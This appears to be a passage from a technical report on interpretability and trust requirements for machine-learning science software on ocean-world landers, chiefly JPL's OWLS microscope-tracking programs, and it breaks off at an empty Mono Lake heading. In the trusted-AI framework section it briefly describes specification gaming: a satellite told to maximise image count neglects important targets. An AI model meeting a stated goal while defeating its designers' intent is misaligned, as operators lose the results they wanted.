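# Interpretability and trust requirements for onboard machine-learning science on deep-space missions

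## Why distant spacecraft must choose which data to send

Onboard science autonomy is software on a spacecraft that analyses instrument data to summarise it, rank it or choose what to observe next. Engineers are developing it largely for missions to the outer solar system, where instruments can record far more data than a radio link can send to Earth. Much of the work concerns the search for life on ocean worlds, moons such as Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus that probably hold liquid water under their ice. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has built a prototype for such missions, the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS), which combines six life-detection instruments with software that analyses their output. Parts of that software use machine learning, in which a model derives rules from examples instead of programmers writing every rule by hand. Scientists on Earth have to judge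 a possible sign of life from what the software sends them, so they need a way to understand and check what it did.

### The radio link

Downlink, the transmission of data from the spacecraft to Earth, gets slower with distance. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the power at the receiving dish to a quarter, and a weaker signal carries fewer bits per second. *The Enceladus Orbilander Mission Concept* (MacKenzie, Neveu and colleagues, 2021) describes a spacecraft that would orbit Enceladus and then land on it. Its planned downlink rate is 40 kilobits per second (kbit/s), with 15% reserved for reports on the spacecraft's condition, which leaves 34 kbit/s for science. The planned rate for a proposed Europa Lander is 48 kbit/s, according to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues,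 2023). Both rates are lower than the 56 kbit/s of a dial-up modem.

Even these rates assume generous use of the Deep Space Network, the large antennas in California, Spain and Australia that NASA's distant missions share. Tan-Wang, Smith and Estabrook (2018), in *Concepts on Maximizing Data Return for a Potential Europa Lander*, calculated 47 kbit/s for the lander with one of the network's 70-metre dishes and 9 kbit/s with a single 34-metre dish. Missions compete for both sizes. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that demand for antenna time exceeds supply by as much as 40% at times, and Physics Today's *The Deep Space Network overburdened and underfunded* reports that its auditors expect the excess to reach 50% by the 2030s.

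The moons' rotation further limits transmission time. A lander on Enceladus would have Earth above its horizon for only part of each 33-hour day, and MacKenzie and colleagues plan one five-hour science transmission per Enceladus day. From Europa, Earth is in view for about 36 hours every three and a half days.

Delay is a separate problem, and a bigger antenna cannot reduce it. Radio waves take a little over eight minutes to cross one astronomical unit, the average distance between Earth and the Sun. A signal from Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. For Jupiter, *Telecommunication Design and Analysis for the Europa Lander Mission* uses a distance of 5 astronomical units, which a signal crosses in about 42 minutes. A signal from Saturn takes roughly 67 to 92 minutes. Sending a question to a lander on one of Saturn's moons and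 getting an answer therefore takes more than two hours, and if the contact period has ended by then, the answer cannot be received until the next one.

### One microscope video

OWLS shows how poorly suited modern laboratory instruments are to a link like this. It examines a single water sample at two scales, using three microscopes to look for cells and three chemical instruments to measure molecules. The chemical instruments first separate the molecules in the liquid by drawing them through a fine tube with an electric field, then measure them in different ways. The data sizes below come from Wronkiewicz and colleagues. The sending times are calculated from the compressed sizes, assuming uninterrupted transmission at the Orbilander's 34 kbit/s.

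| Instrument | What it records | Raw size (MB) | Losslessly compressed (MB) | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital holographic microscope | Video of particles moving in a volume of water | 1,258 | 1,095 | 72 hours |
| Fluorescence light-field microscope | Video of particles that glow under a laser, naturally or through a dye | 1,258 | 523 | 34 hours |
| Mass spectrometer | Masses of molecules such as amino acids | 100 | 71 | 4.6 hours |
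| High-resolution fluorescence imager | Still images in finer detail | 21 | 16 | 1 hour |
| Conductivity detector | Organic molecules important to metabolism on Earth | 9 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| Laser-induced fluorescence detector | The balance of left- and right-handed amino acids | 1 | 1 | 4 minutes |

The holographic video in the first row lasts 20 seconds and takes up 1,258 megabytes. Lossless compression, which lets the receiver rebuild the file exactly, reduces it to 1,095 megabytes, or 8.76 billion bits. Sending that at 34,000 bits per second would take about three days of continuous transmission. A lander with five hours of science downlink per Enceladus day would need just over 14 contact periods, spread across about 19 Earth days.

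The Orbilander's planned surface measurements total 24 gigabits, less data than three such videos. NASA's *Enceladus Orbilander* (2023) puts the total return over the spacecraft's full life, in orbit and on the ground, at about one terabit. That would be enough for about 38 minutes of holographic video if the spacecraft sent nothing else.

The comparison is a little unfair because the Orbilander would not carry OWLS. MacKenzie and colleagues chose measurements that fit the link. One instrument is a sequencer that reads long molecules as they pass through tiny pores, and they limited the number of pores that record data because more would produce an unmanageable amount. Missions are normally designed this way, and the OWLS team wants an alternative.

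### Recording less, or compressing more

Missions with a slow link to Earth usually take only as many observations as they can send. The Orbilander concept proposes up to seven observations with most of its life-detection instruments during its 176-day primary surface phase. Seven may be enough to detect a signal that appears in every sample. But if only one observation in a hundred contains clear evidence of a living cell, seven observations have about a 7% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% takes around 300.

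One lucky observation would not settle much either. Scientists would need many more to learn how common the signal is, compare it with its surroundings and rule out non-living causes, according to Wronkiewicz and colleagues. Their field test at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California, shows how rare a signal can be. In several hours of holographic video, two organisms were unmistakably swimming, for 12 seconds. A handful of 20-second clips chosen without seeing the footage would very probably have missed both.

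Launch opportunities to Mars come every 26 months and the trip takes less than a year, so a later mission can look again. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) note that the journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years and argue that the step-by-step exploration used on Mars cannot work there.

Compression provides only limited savings. Lossless compression shrank the holographic video by only 13%. Lossy methods, such as JPEG for photographs, discard some detail and can make a file 10 to 50 times smaller with little visible damage. But their designers aimed to hide the damage from human viewers, and the remaining distortions can still cause measurement errors, so scientists can safely use only mild settings.

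Wronkiewicz and colleagues write that a mission could produce up to 10,000 times more raw data than its spacecraft could return, while JPL's *Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor* aims for a thousandfold reduction. Laser communication might improve data rates by at most 40 times, and lossy compression can shrink data by at most 50 times. Together they would give a factor of 2,000, which meets the thousandfold target, but only with compression strong enough to put the science at risk. A method designed around what the scientists are looking for can discard far more, because most of a video of drifting specks is of no interest to them.

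### What counts as science autonomy

Spacecraft have made some decisions for themselves for decades, but most of those decisions don't involve science data. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari et al., 2020) treats navigation, fault management and the analysis of instrument data as separate functions. Deep Impact, a NASA mission that drove a probe into a comet, needed onboard navigation because the probe was approaching a 7 km-wide target at 10 km per second, too fast for anyone on Earth to steer it in time. Fault management deals with the health of the craft. When Jupiter's radiation upset the Galileo orbiter, onboard software kept the spacecraft at a safe temperature until operators regained control. A rover's driving software belongs with these functions because its job is to move the vehicle safely.

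Those functions are needed for speed. The main reason for science autonomy is usually data volume, although fleeting events can also call for a quick decision. *Science Autonomy for Ocean Worlds Astrobiology* (2024) gives a broad set of examples, including software that adjusts an instrument in response to its own results. JPL uses a narrower term, Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy (OSIA), for the part that works on the content of instrument data. Wronkiewicz and colleagues divide OSIA into summarising observations and ranking them, and they insist that such software should never claim to reach a scientific conclusion, which they leave to people.

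In practice, some software crosses this boundary. OSIA can alert a planning system that a follow-up observation would be worthwhile, and AEGIS, a program on two Mars rovers, already picks rock targets for their laser instruments. The separation is still useful for thinking about errors, because operators find out when a navigation error puts the spacecraft in the wrong place, while a mistake in handling science data may leave no sign on Earth.

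### The operating loop

Wronkiewicz and colleagues describe the work of a lander and its ground team (the scientists and operators on Earth who read the data and send commands) as a seven-step loop.

1. The lander collects a sample, and its instruments record an observation. The full recording is the raw data.
2. Onboard software assesses the recording and extracts from it a much smaller file, the summary product. Its configuration governs this step: the uploaded thresholds, weights and model parameters that determine what the software looks for and sends. So do any specific requests from Earth.
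3. The software ranks the available products by estimated scientific value. It can also take into account what it has already sent, so as not to fill the link with near-duplicates.
4. The lander transmits from the top of the list down. Whatever does not fit stays in storage on board, where the ground team may still ask for it later.
5. The ground team compares the new data with its open scientific questions and decides whether the software needs redirecting.
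6. If it does, scientists and operators prepare a new configuration.
7. They transmit it, along with any requests for particular observations, and the next round begins.

People take part only in the last three steps. A lander on Enceladus would have one contact per 33-hour day, and people would need time to study the data it sent, so a correction would usually reach it at the next contact or later. Until then, the software would keep using the old settings, so a poorly chosen threshold could affect several days of data.

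### Models and their mistakes

Machine learning comes in at step 2. A first example is the holographic microscope's software, which detects the particles in each video frame and joins their positions over time into tracks. For each track, it calculates 23 features, which are measured properties that a model takes as input, such as average speed and how much the path wanders. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, uses these features to estimate the probability that the particle was swimming rather than just drifting with the water.

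The classifier learns its rule from training data, which are examples with known answers. Wronkiewicz and colleagues had people label 778 particle tracks, 213 of them showing swimming, in laboratory videos from this microscope. Labelled examples like these can train a classifier or, if kept out of the training, test it. Because the labelled organisms all came from Earth, good results on them don't show how the same model would perform on something that moves in an unfamiliar way.

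A false positive would be a drifting grain that the model marks as a swimmer, and a false negative would be a swimmer that it marks as a grain. These errors have very different consequences for a mission. Wronkiewicz and colleagues see no intrinsic harm in sending false positives as long as real finds arrive with them, and a near miss may even be useful for comparison. But if false positives fill the downlink and leave no room for real finds, they regard the loss as effectively infinite. The ranking in step 3 also uses the model's probabilities, which are most useful when they are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tracks scored at 80% really are swimmers.

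Several types of model can do this job. A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the average speed is above a certain value and, if so, whether the path doubles back. A random forest combines the answers of many trees, each trained on a different random portion of the data, which usually makes it more accurate than one tree but harder to interpret. Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations, with weights that training adjusts step by step. Large networks have millions of weights or more, so no one can trace by hand how they produced a particular output.

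A small decision tree is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs lead to its output. For more complex models, researchers can compute a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a decision after the model has made it. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a model's output among its features. A scientist can read the rule that produced an interpretable model's answer, but a post-hoc explanation can be incomplete or misleading even when the model is right.

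### Trust and the missing data

Trust is a scientist's willingness to rely on the software. The software is trustworthy to the extent that it works well and fails in ways people can detect. Trust often does not match trustworthiness. A clear display can make people confident in a weak classifier, and a team may refuse to use an excellent one because it came without an explanation. Wronkiewicz and colleagues propose six requirements to "engender trust" among those with a stake in a mission. Trust alone would be a poor goal, and the requirements are worth more if they also let scientists find out when the software does not deserve it.

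In an ordinary laboratory, a researcher who doubts an analysis can check the original recording. An Enceladus team could also request the original, but sending a single holographic video would take up 19 days of contact periods, and the team would first need a reason to choose that video from all those in storage. If the software failed to detect a swimming cell, its summary may well give the team no reason to request the video, which could then stay in storage unseen.

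False negatives are also harder to detect from Earth. Scientists inspect the data that arrives, so they will catch many of the false positives, but data the software wrongly rejects stays on the spacecraft. A team that judged the software only by the data it received could think it much more reliable than it is.

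## What scientists require before they rely on onboard analysis

Because onboard software comes between scientists and their raw data, Wronkiewicz and colleagues propose six requirements for it. Most concern what the software must send with its results so that people on Earth have a chance of noticing an error.

1. The software should summarise each observation in several overlapping ways, using unrelated methods that rest on different assumptions. With only one summary, scientists would have nothing to compare it with if its assumptions failed. At Mono Lake the particle tracker performed badly in crowded water, but a simpler summary image still showed the two swimming organisms.
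2. Selected raw data should accompany the summaries. A summary keeps only what its designers thought important, so without some of the original recording scientists could not check a surprising result or apply a better method years later.
3. The ranking should reflect the scientists' stated targets, the differences between observations and the data already on Earth. A ranking by target alone could fill the link with near-identical examples and neglect anything the scientists had not thought to look for.
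4. The software should report enough about how it treated each observation for the ground team to see when it needs new settings. Otherwise an instrument could drift, or the samples could turn out to be unlike anything in the laboratory, and the software would carry on with unsuitable settings.
5. Scientists should learn enough about the stored observations to request particular ones, and their requests should go to the front of the queue. This protects the mission against mistakes in the ranking itself, which could otherwise keep a valuable recording on the spacecraft.
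6. Every extracted value should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A bare number can look more precise than it is, and a model can produce a plausible number from data that it does not fit.

A model doesn't have to be interpretable to meet the six requirements, which mainly concern giving scientists something to check a result against. A random forest too large for anyone to follow could meet all of them, while a simple decision tree would fail most if the spacecraft sent back only the tree's conclusions.

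Those checks use up bandwidth. In the holographic microscope's summaries, small crops of the original video make up 29% of the data in the smallest version and 67% in a fuller one. Teams that want stronger evidence for each observation therefore have to accept fewer of them.

### From a broad aim to a testable number

Space missions organize their requirements in a hierarchy. Level 1 states the main science objective, and each lower level is more specific, down to level 4, which sets the performance of individual components. The following chain of requirements comes from the hierarchy that Wronkiewicz and colleagues wrote for the OWLS field test.

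| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OWLS must investigate natural samples for molecular and cellular evidence of life, without human direction | This is the project's main goal |
| 2 | The project must summarise and rank observations so as to return as much evidence for life as possible | Slow links and long delays rule out sending most raw data |
| 3 | The software must rank data products by expected scientific value | There may be more summaries than the link can carry, and a transmission may stop early |
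| 4 | The tracker must produce fewer than 10 false track points per frame of an uncrowded video | False detections could crowd out real biosignatures |

A false track point is a position where the tracker wrongly places a particle. On laboratory videos the tracker averaged 8.45 false points per frame, which was low enough to pass but adds up to about 2,500 over a 300-frame video. Many of them should do little harm, because the software discards very short tracks and scores a video on only five of its tracks, favouring long ones that look like swimming.

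The limit applies only to uncrowded videos. Wronkiewicz and colleagues designed the tracker for particles about 100 pixels apart. The water at Mono Lake was far more crowded than that, so the passing score did not show that the tracker would work on the samples they collected there. They relied instead on data-quality reports, a separate requirement, which showed the crowding on the first day.

The level 3 requirement sets no minimum accuracy, so a poor ranking would satisfy it. Wronkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a mission could specify how closely the software's ranking must match one based on human labels.

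Several of the six requirements are missing from the requirements tables for the microscope software. The tables don't specify overlapping summaries, supporting raw data or priority for manual requests, although the team built all three. A flight project that needs to save money or computing power can more easily drop a feature that isn't a formal requirement.

Level 4 includes two modest interpretability requirements. The software must express its estimate of swimming as a probability, so that scientists can set a threshold they understand, and it must keep logs detailed enough to help explain its behaviour. The team chose all these values for a field test and expects each mission to set its own, based on its data budget and risk tolerance.

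### The unequal cost of errors

Wronkiewicz and colleagues want at least one transmission to contain compelling evidence of life. They accept that the software may miss some biosignatures and return false positives. Even clear mistakes can be useful, because the team can learn from them what else is in the water and how to improve the software.

False positives do more harm when less downlink capacity is left. A five-hour contact at 34 kbit/s carries 76.5 megabytes, enough for the fuller summaries of about 53 holographic videos if the lander sends nothing else. Suppose it has analysed 200 videos and only one contains a swimming cell. If the software wrongly ranks 5% of the others above that video, the lander sends about ten false positives first and still has room for the summary of the cell video. If the software wrongly ranks 40% above it, about 80 false positives are ahead in the queue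 and the lander can't send that summary during the contact.

If the video misses one contact, it stays in storage and the spacecraft can send it later. But if new false positives keep entering the queue ahead of it, the video may never be sent, and the mission may fail as a result. The proposed Europa Lander would operate for only 30 days, which leaves little time to notice and correct the problem.

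Some false negatives are also tolerable. Wronkiewicz and colleagues assume that a properly prepared sample containing life would hold more than one organism, so the software can miss some and still find others. They require the tracker to cover only 50% of the true tracks, and it covered 84.7% on laboratory videos.

This reasoning works best when the misses are unrelated. If the software misses an organism because it moves in an unfamiliar way, it will probably miss all the others of the same kind. In one laboratory video where people had labelled ten swimmers, the software gave its top five tracks probabilities of only about 40% to 60%. The swimmers followed slow curves, which were rare in the training data.

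### The trusted AI framework

The six requirements build on earlier work by JPL and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems. The corporation defines trusted AI as a capability that gives reasonable confidence that it has met its users' objectives, properly and interpretably, over its lifetime.

Slingerland and Perry (2021), in *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments*, turn that definition into a process. Developers first specify the task and the data. If they specify the task badly, the software can meet its stated goal without doing what they intended. For example, a satellite told to take as many images as possible may neglect important targets far from where it is pointing, because the goal doesn't account for importance. The developers then measure several attributes of trust, and once the system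 is in use they monitor it and keep a safe way to interrupt it.

The definitions below are Slingerland and Perry's, in paraphrase. The examples apply them to a life-detection lander.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example on a lander |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Consistent predictions on routine inputs | Two similar videos of drifting grains receive similar scores |
| Confidence | Stated probabilities that match actual performance | The classifier's swimming probabilities are well calibrated |
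| Uncertainty | The ability to recognise inputs outside the expected range | The software flags a particle unlike any in its training data |
| Adversarial robustness | Consistent outputs on deliberately misleading inputs | Probably a minor concern, since nobody is disguising the samples |
| Interpretability | How well a user can understand and agree with the reasons for an output | A scientist sees that a sharp change of direction raised a track's score |
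| Familiarity | How often a user can correctly and confidently predict what the system will do | Scientists guess which videos the software will rank highest |
| Fairness | How much bias affects predictions about a subgroup | Organisms missing from the training data receive lower scores |

The difference between confidence and uncertainty matters on an ocean world because a model can be well calibrated for organisms from Earth and still be confidently wrong about something new. Wronkiewicz and colleagues' sixth requirement covers both confidence and uncertainty, since they want uncertainty estimates to reveal a mismatch between the model and the data. But their level 4 requirement for the classifier covers only the probability of swimming, and nothing at that level requires the classifier to flag a track unlike its training examples.

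The definition of interpretability includes the user's agreement, which is a weakness for this kind of science. Scientists tend to agree with reasons that match what they know about life on Earth, and an unfamiliar organism might not fit those reasons. Familiarity with the software is easier to test, because a team can write down predictions of its output, run it and count how many were right.

Slingerland and Perry also propose that the trust needed should rise with the task's importance to the mission, the algorithm's complexity and the authority people give it. The OWLS software has limited authority, since it only summarises and ranks, but its task is critical because the mission depends on what it sends.

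Mandrake, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework*, tried the framework on two JPL projects, OWLS and Machine learning-based Analytics for Automated Rover Systems (MAARS), a set of algorithms meant to make a rover safer and more productive. The projects suit the comparison because their errors have different consequences. An error in MAARS could put the rover at risk, while an error in OWLS could leave the best data unsent on a healthy spacecraft. Amini, Ono and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, used the experience to revise the framework for space missions. They relate the level of trust required to how critical the software is and who has a stake in it. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) still lists the framework in its AI strategy as a way to verify and test mission-critical systems.

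The OWLS team built a simple version of the whole system early, then met scientists and instrument developers every two weeks to review the results. Early summary images helped them find clogs that disturbed the flow of water, and a check for dropped video frames revealed that background programs were overloading the computer. These discoveries gave the instrument developers a reason to value the software before anyone asked them to rely on it to detect signs of life.

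The team also deliberately kept the algorithms simple. They chose a particle-tracking method partly because the scientists already knew it, and they found that simpler methods made decisions easier to explain. This may have made the software easier to accept, but it does not show that simpler methods were more reliable. The team compared three classical types of model and no neural network, so it is unknown whether keeping the algorithms simple reduced accuracy.

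### Grading trust as well as readiness

NASA grades technology on nine readiness levels, from a basic idea to equipment proven in flight. Wronkiewicz and colleagues place OWLS at level 5, which they say is the level needed for a mission proposal. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, argue that this scale is not enough for autonomous software. Its abilities are harder to measure than a device's mass or power use, engineers cannot fully reproduce space conditions on Earth, and people have to give the software some of their authority. They therefore propose a two-dimensional scale that covers both readiness and trust.

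Hobbs and colleagues name four groups whose trust matters: the technology's advocates, the engineers and testers, the mission's operators, and the people who use the results. Many mission scientists belong to the last group and may not have helped build or test the software.

Hobbs and colleagues also review research in which people often assumed at first that automation was perfect, then quickly lost confidence after an error. People with heavy workloads may rely on a system they do not trust. The scientists at Mono Lake were too busy collecting data to watch hours of video, so their use of the summaries is good evidence that the summaries helped but weaker evidence that the scientists trusted them.

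The same research suggests that false positives could be harmful even when the downlink has plenty of room for them. Pilots have switched off critical alarm systems that gave frequent false alarms, and a science team could similarly start to ignore highly ranked results. The effect may be weaker for scientists, who have hours to study a result where a pilot may have seconds. But unlike pilots, who usually find out when an alarm has failed to sound, scientists often would not learn that the software had missed something, so experience alone will not teach them how far to rely on it.

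Earning trust in onboard software can take years, even when the software does not judge science data. JPL (2025) describes earning trust as a process that covers a system's full life cycle. JPL engineers began work on an onboard planner for the Perseverance rover in 2016, started formal testing in 2021 and put the planner into operation in October 2023.

### Requirements for an unfamiliar place

A hierarchy of requirements assumes that scientists know in advance what a mission is looking for. NASA's mission proposals normally include a science traceability matrix, a table that links each science goal to the measurements and instruments needed to meet it. In their report on a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies, Ono and colleagues argue that a fixed matrix is too rigid for missions to places no one has visited. When scientists planned Cassini, they had no good reason to expect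 signs of habitability at Enceladus. The spacecraft later discovered the moon's plume and flew through it, but with instruments designed to study only small molecules.

Some researchers want future spacecraft to form and test hypotheses on board as they learn about their surroundings. This goal conflicts with Wronkiewicz and colleagues' rule that onboard software should never claim to reach a scientific conclusion. It would also make the software harder to test in advance, since engineers cannot define a passing result for a question that nobody has asked yet.

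Much of the older approach would still apply if the scientists changed what they were looking for. Raw data to support the results, overlapping summaries and accurate uncertainty estimates are useful for any target, while a limit on false track points matters only when the target is moving particles. A mission to an unfamiliar place would therefore benefit from fixing its reporting requirements before launch and leaving more of its detection thresholds to be set later.

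Software that adjusts the spacecraft's instruments would need further safeguards. The ground team can have software redo a bad summary from the stored recording, but if the software chose the wrong instrument settings before the recording began, the data that scientists need may not exist.

### Who wrote the lists

Most of these lists come from people who develop or assess autonomous systems. Slingerland and Perry write that the original framework was developed in late 2019 and early 2020 through a review of other organisations' efforts, a literature search and meetings with the corporation's own AI experts. Mandrake and colleagues interviewed JPL staff about trust, but those staff were responsible for developing autonomy, so the interviews are better evidence of what developers expect to win acceptance than of what a scientist would need before announcing a discovery.

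The lists also share authors. Lukas Mandrake and Gary Doran of JPL worked on both 2022 framework papers and the six requirements. Martin Feather of JPL and Benjamen Bycroft of the Aerospace Corporation worked on the framework papers and the readiness levels. Masahiro Ono, who led the Keck report, also contributed to the framework papers. Agreement between the lists is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be.

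Scientists influenced OWLS directly through the fortnightly meetings. Wronkiewicz and colleagues report the results of those meetings, but they did not survey scientists systematically. People who help build a system may also trust it more readily than outside researchers who have to judge its findings.

A mission with a less restrictive data link might want to send back raw data before relying on software to select from it. *Distributed Instruments for Planetary Surface Science* (Rossi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept from the early 1990s for sixteen Mars landers, each producing about 100 megabits a day, largely because of its seismometer. The planners thought they could reduce this to 10 megabits, but only once they understood the seismic environment well enough to let software pick out the events. A lander on Enceladus could not easily start with raw data, because a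 single holographic video, even after lossless compression, would fill more than 14 of its five-hour contacts.

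## Summarising raw observations so that scientists can check them

A lander on Enceladus could rarely send a whole microscope video, so scientists would have to check the software's work mainly from its summary products. OWLS has two programs that summarise its videos. Holographic Examination for Lifelike Motility (HELM) searches the holographic videos for particles that seem to swim. FLFM Autonomous Motility Evaluation (FAME) tracks glowing particles in videos from the fluorescence light-field microscope (FLFM) and also measures their brightness and colour. The two microscopes film the same water at the same time, and both programs use the same tracking method.

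The holographic microscope records particles at every depth of the water chamber in one flat image, where each particle appears as a set of rings that widens with distance from the central plane. The fluorescence microscope images particles through an array of tiny lenses, which turn each particle into a grid of bright spots. A computer can refocus either kind of image at any depth, but refocusing the full volume of one video takes hours even on a modern computer on Earth. HELM and FAME instead analyse the unfocused images and treat the rings and grids as noise, which makes them most sensitive to particles near the central plane.

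### Four assumptions about the sample

Wronkiewicz and colleagues based both programs on four assumptions about the water.

1. A properly prepared sample that contains life will contain more than one organism. Antarctic sites that resemble ocean worlds average about 74,000 cells per millilitre, and the Europa Lander study recommended being able to detect as few as 100.
2. Organisms move freely through the chamber and do not favour any part of it. Some should then pass near the central plane, where the software can detect them.
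3. The water is uncrowded, with particles about 100 pixels apart, so that the software can tell their paths apart.
4. Particles are well resolved. They are between 6 and 50 pixels across and move less than 6 pixels from one frame to the next.

The first assumption depends heavily on how the lander prepares the sample. Water flows through the chamber at 5 microlitres per minute, so about 1.7 microlitres enter during a 20-second video. At 100 cells per millilitre, only one new cell would enter every six videos. The lander could concentrate the sample to bring in more cells, but this would also push the other particles closer together, which might break the third assumption.

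Unfamiliar organisms might break the other two. Cells that cling to the chamber walls would seldom cross the central plane, and a very fast swimmer could cover more than 6 pixels between frames. A mission can adjust the filter, flow rate, frame rate and focus to suit the organisms it expects. The software directly checks for only one of the four problems, crowding.

### From video to tracks

A standard video has 300 frames, each 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. HELM first halves the width and height of every frame, which leaves a quarter of the pixels and reduces the computing needed later. Particle locations become somewhat less precise, but the software can still go back to the original frames for detail.

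HELM then takes each pixel's median value over the whole video as the background and subtracts it from every frame. This removes anything that stays still, such as a mark on the glass, but it can also remove a cell that stays in one place for more than half the video.

Next come the quality checks.

| What the software checks | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Average brightness of each frame | A wrongly set laser or a blockage in the water flow |
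| Average change from one frame to the next | Vibration or an overcrowded sample |
| Estimated density of particles | Too many crossing paths for reliable tracking |
| Time between frames | An overloaded computer |
| Pattern left by the three lasers (holographic videos only) | Scientists may be unable to refocus the images |

Some instrument faults can look like signs of life. If the microscope shakes, drifting grains seem to jerk about as if swimming. The check on frame-to-frame change detected this problem in two test videos, one with steady vibration and one in which something bumped the microscope. When a video fails a check, the software records the failure in a plain-text log and can move the video down the transmission queue.

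To find particles, HELM marks every pixel that differs substantially from the background. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups marked pixels that lie close together and ignores isolated ones. Any group of a suitable size counts as a particle, whatever its shape, which is useful when nobody knows what an organism will look like.

HELM links these particles into tracks in two stages. It first matches the particles in each frame with those in the next, choosing the combination of matches with the lowest total penalty, where a greater distance carries a larger penalty. If a particle disappears for a few frames, perhaps behind another one, its track breaks. The second stage searches the whole video for track fragments that fit together.

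The method relies on a particle usually being closer to its own last position than to any other particle's. This is a safe assumption when particles are 100 pixels apart and move less than 6 pixels per frame. But if two particles are only 10 pixels apart and one moves 6 pixels towards the other, it ends up 4 pixels from its neighbour's old position and 6 from its own. The software may then link it to the wrong track, which could show a sudden turn that neither particle made.

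HELM then calculates the 23 movement features for each track. One of them, sinuosity, is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A grain that drifts 200 pixels in a straight line scores 1, while a cell that travels 600 pixels and ends 200 pixels from where it started scores 3. Other features measure whether movement repeats after one or two seconds.

Another feature measures how a particle's distance from its starting point grows with time. In four times as long, a small grain jostled only by water molecules gets about twice as far on average, while a steady swimmer gets four times as far. A grain carried by the current also moves steadily, so HELM compares each track's speed and direction with those of the other tracks in the same video. The classifier uses all these features to estimate the probability that a particle is swimming.

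FAME follows the same steps and also records each particle's maximum brightness in every colour channel. Tracking is easier in FAME because most particles do not glow, so its images are almost black between the ones that do.

### What each product lets a scientist check

The lander would send the results of each video as a bundle of files. The sizes below are averages for laboratory videos. Where a cell has two values, the first is for one crop per track and the second is for five.

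| Product | HELM (kB) | FAME (kB) | What a scientist can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality data | 3.7 | 2.4 | Whether the recording was good enough to analyse |
| Motion history image | 355.4 | 360.6 | Whether anything moved differently from its surroundings |
| Track coordinates | 115.5 | 25.9 | Where each particle went and how the software measured its movement |
| Full-resolution crops | 191.8 or 959.0 | 171.0 or 855.0 | What the particle looked like |
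| Ranking values | 0.2 | 0.2 | How the software assessed the video |
| Total | 666.6 or 1,433.8 | 560.1 or 1,244.1 | |

At the Orbilander's 34 kbit/s, a HELM bundle would take 2.6 to 5.6 minutes to send, compared with three days for the losslessly compressed video. The project requires a thousandfold reduction from the raw video. The smaller HELM bundle meets this requirement with a reduction of 1,888 times, but the larger one falls short at 878 times. Both FAME versions meet it.

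The motion history image turns the whole video into one picture. Each pixel's colour shows when that pixel changed most. A drifting grain leaves a fairly straight streak that runs the same way as its neighbours', while a swimmer may leave a curve, a spiral or a path that doubles back. JPL's *Onboard Science Autonomy* describes the colours as a way to separate drifting debris from swimming organisms by eye.

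HELM can make this image without grouping pixels into particles or linking particles into tracks, so the image may still show what happened if the tracker fails. The image and the tracks are not completely independent, though, because a shaking microscope would spoil both. The image also stores only one time for each pixel, so where two paths cross, it records only the particle that caused the larger change.

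The track coordinates let scientists check the measurements in more detail. The ground team can use them to recalculate the 23 features, which the lander does not send. The team can also try a different classifier on the same tracks without requesting more data from the lander. The coordinates do not include particles that the tracker missed, so scientists need the motion history image to find those.

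The crops, which the OWLS team calls portraits, are small pieces of the original full-resolution frames. Scientists can refocus them on Earth to examine a particle's shape or search for structures inside a cell. They could also compare several crops from one track to see whether the tracker had jumped from one particle to another. A tight crop could cut off the outer rings of a particle far from the central plane and make it harder to refocus. Operators can choose the size of the crops and the number per track, and they can limit HELM to crops of particles that seem to swim.

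The quality data help scientists decide how far to rely on the rest of the bundle. For example, if the log records crowded water, a sharp turn in a track may be a linking mistake. These data take up less than 1% of either HELM bundle, so leaving them out would barely shrink the bundle.

### How accurate the tracks are

Wronkiewicz and colleagues tested the tracker on 41 laboratory videos in which people had marked the particles' paths, and scored it with two standard measures, alpha and beta. To calculate alpha, a program pairs each human-marked track with at most one of the software's tracks and adds up the distances between them, frame by frame. Any distance above a set limit counts as the limit, and so does a missing point. Alpha is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a tracker that found nothing.

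The HELM tracker's average alpha was 0.572, so its total error was about 43% of what it would have been if it had found no tracks. *MSP-tracker* (Richens, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2025), which describes software that follows vesicles inside fly cells, explains that alpha ignores spurious tracks, while beta penalises them and can never be higher than alpha. HELM's average beta was 0.474.

These scores are moderate and seem low beside the 84.7% of true tracks that the tracker covered in the same videos. Broken tracks probably explain much of the difference. If the software follows a swimmer in three pieces, it may cover nearly the whole path, but only one piece counts towards alpha. So a track in the coordinates may well be part of a longer path, and the moment it ends may have no biological meaning.

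The test was also fairly lenient. The team set the distance limit at 25 pixels, rather than the 4 or so suggested by the microscope's optical resolution, because particles in unfocused images have no sharp position. They tuned the tracker on some of the videos they later used to score it, and they had chosen videos without instrument faults. However, people marked only the particles that stood out, an average of 19 per video, so some of the tracks counted as spurious may have followed real but unmarked particles.

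The team generated 360 artificial videos, with three densities of particles and six levels of visibility, to measure the effect of crowding. The non-swimmers moved at random, and the swimmers followed paths modelled on those of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga. In crowded videos the tracker's scores fell by more than half, and making the particles stand out more from the background helped little. A mission with this problem would gain more by diluting its samples than by improving the contrast of its images.

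### The Mono Lake test

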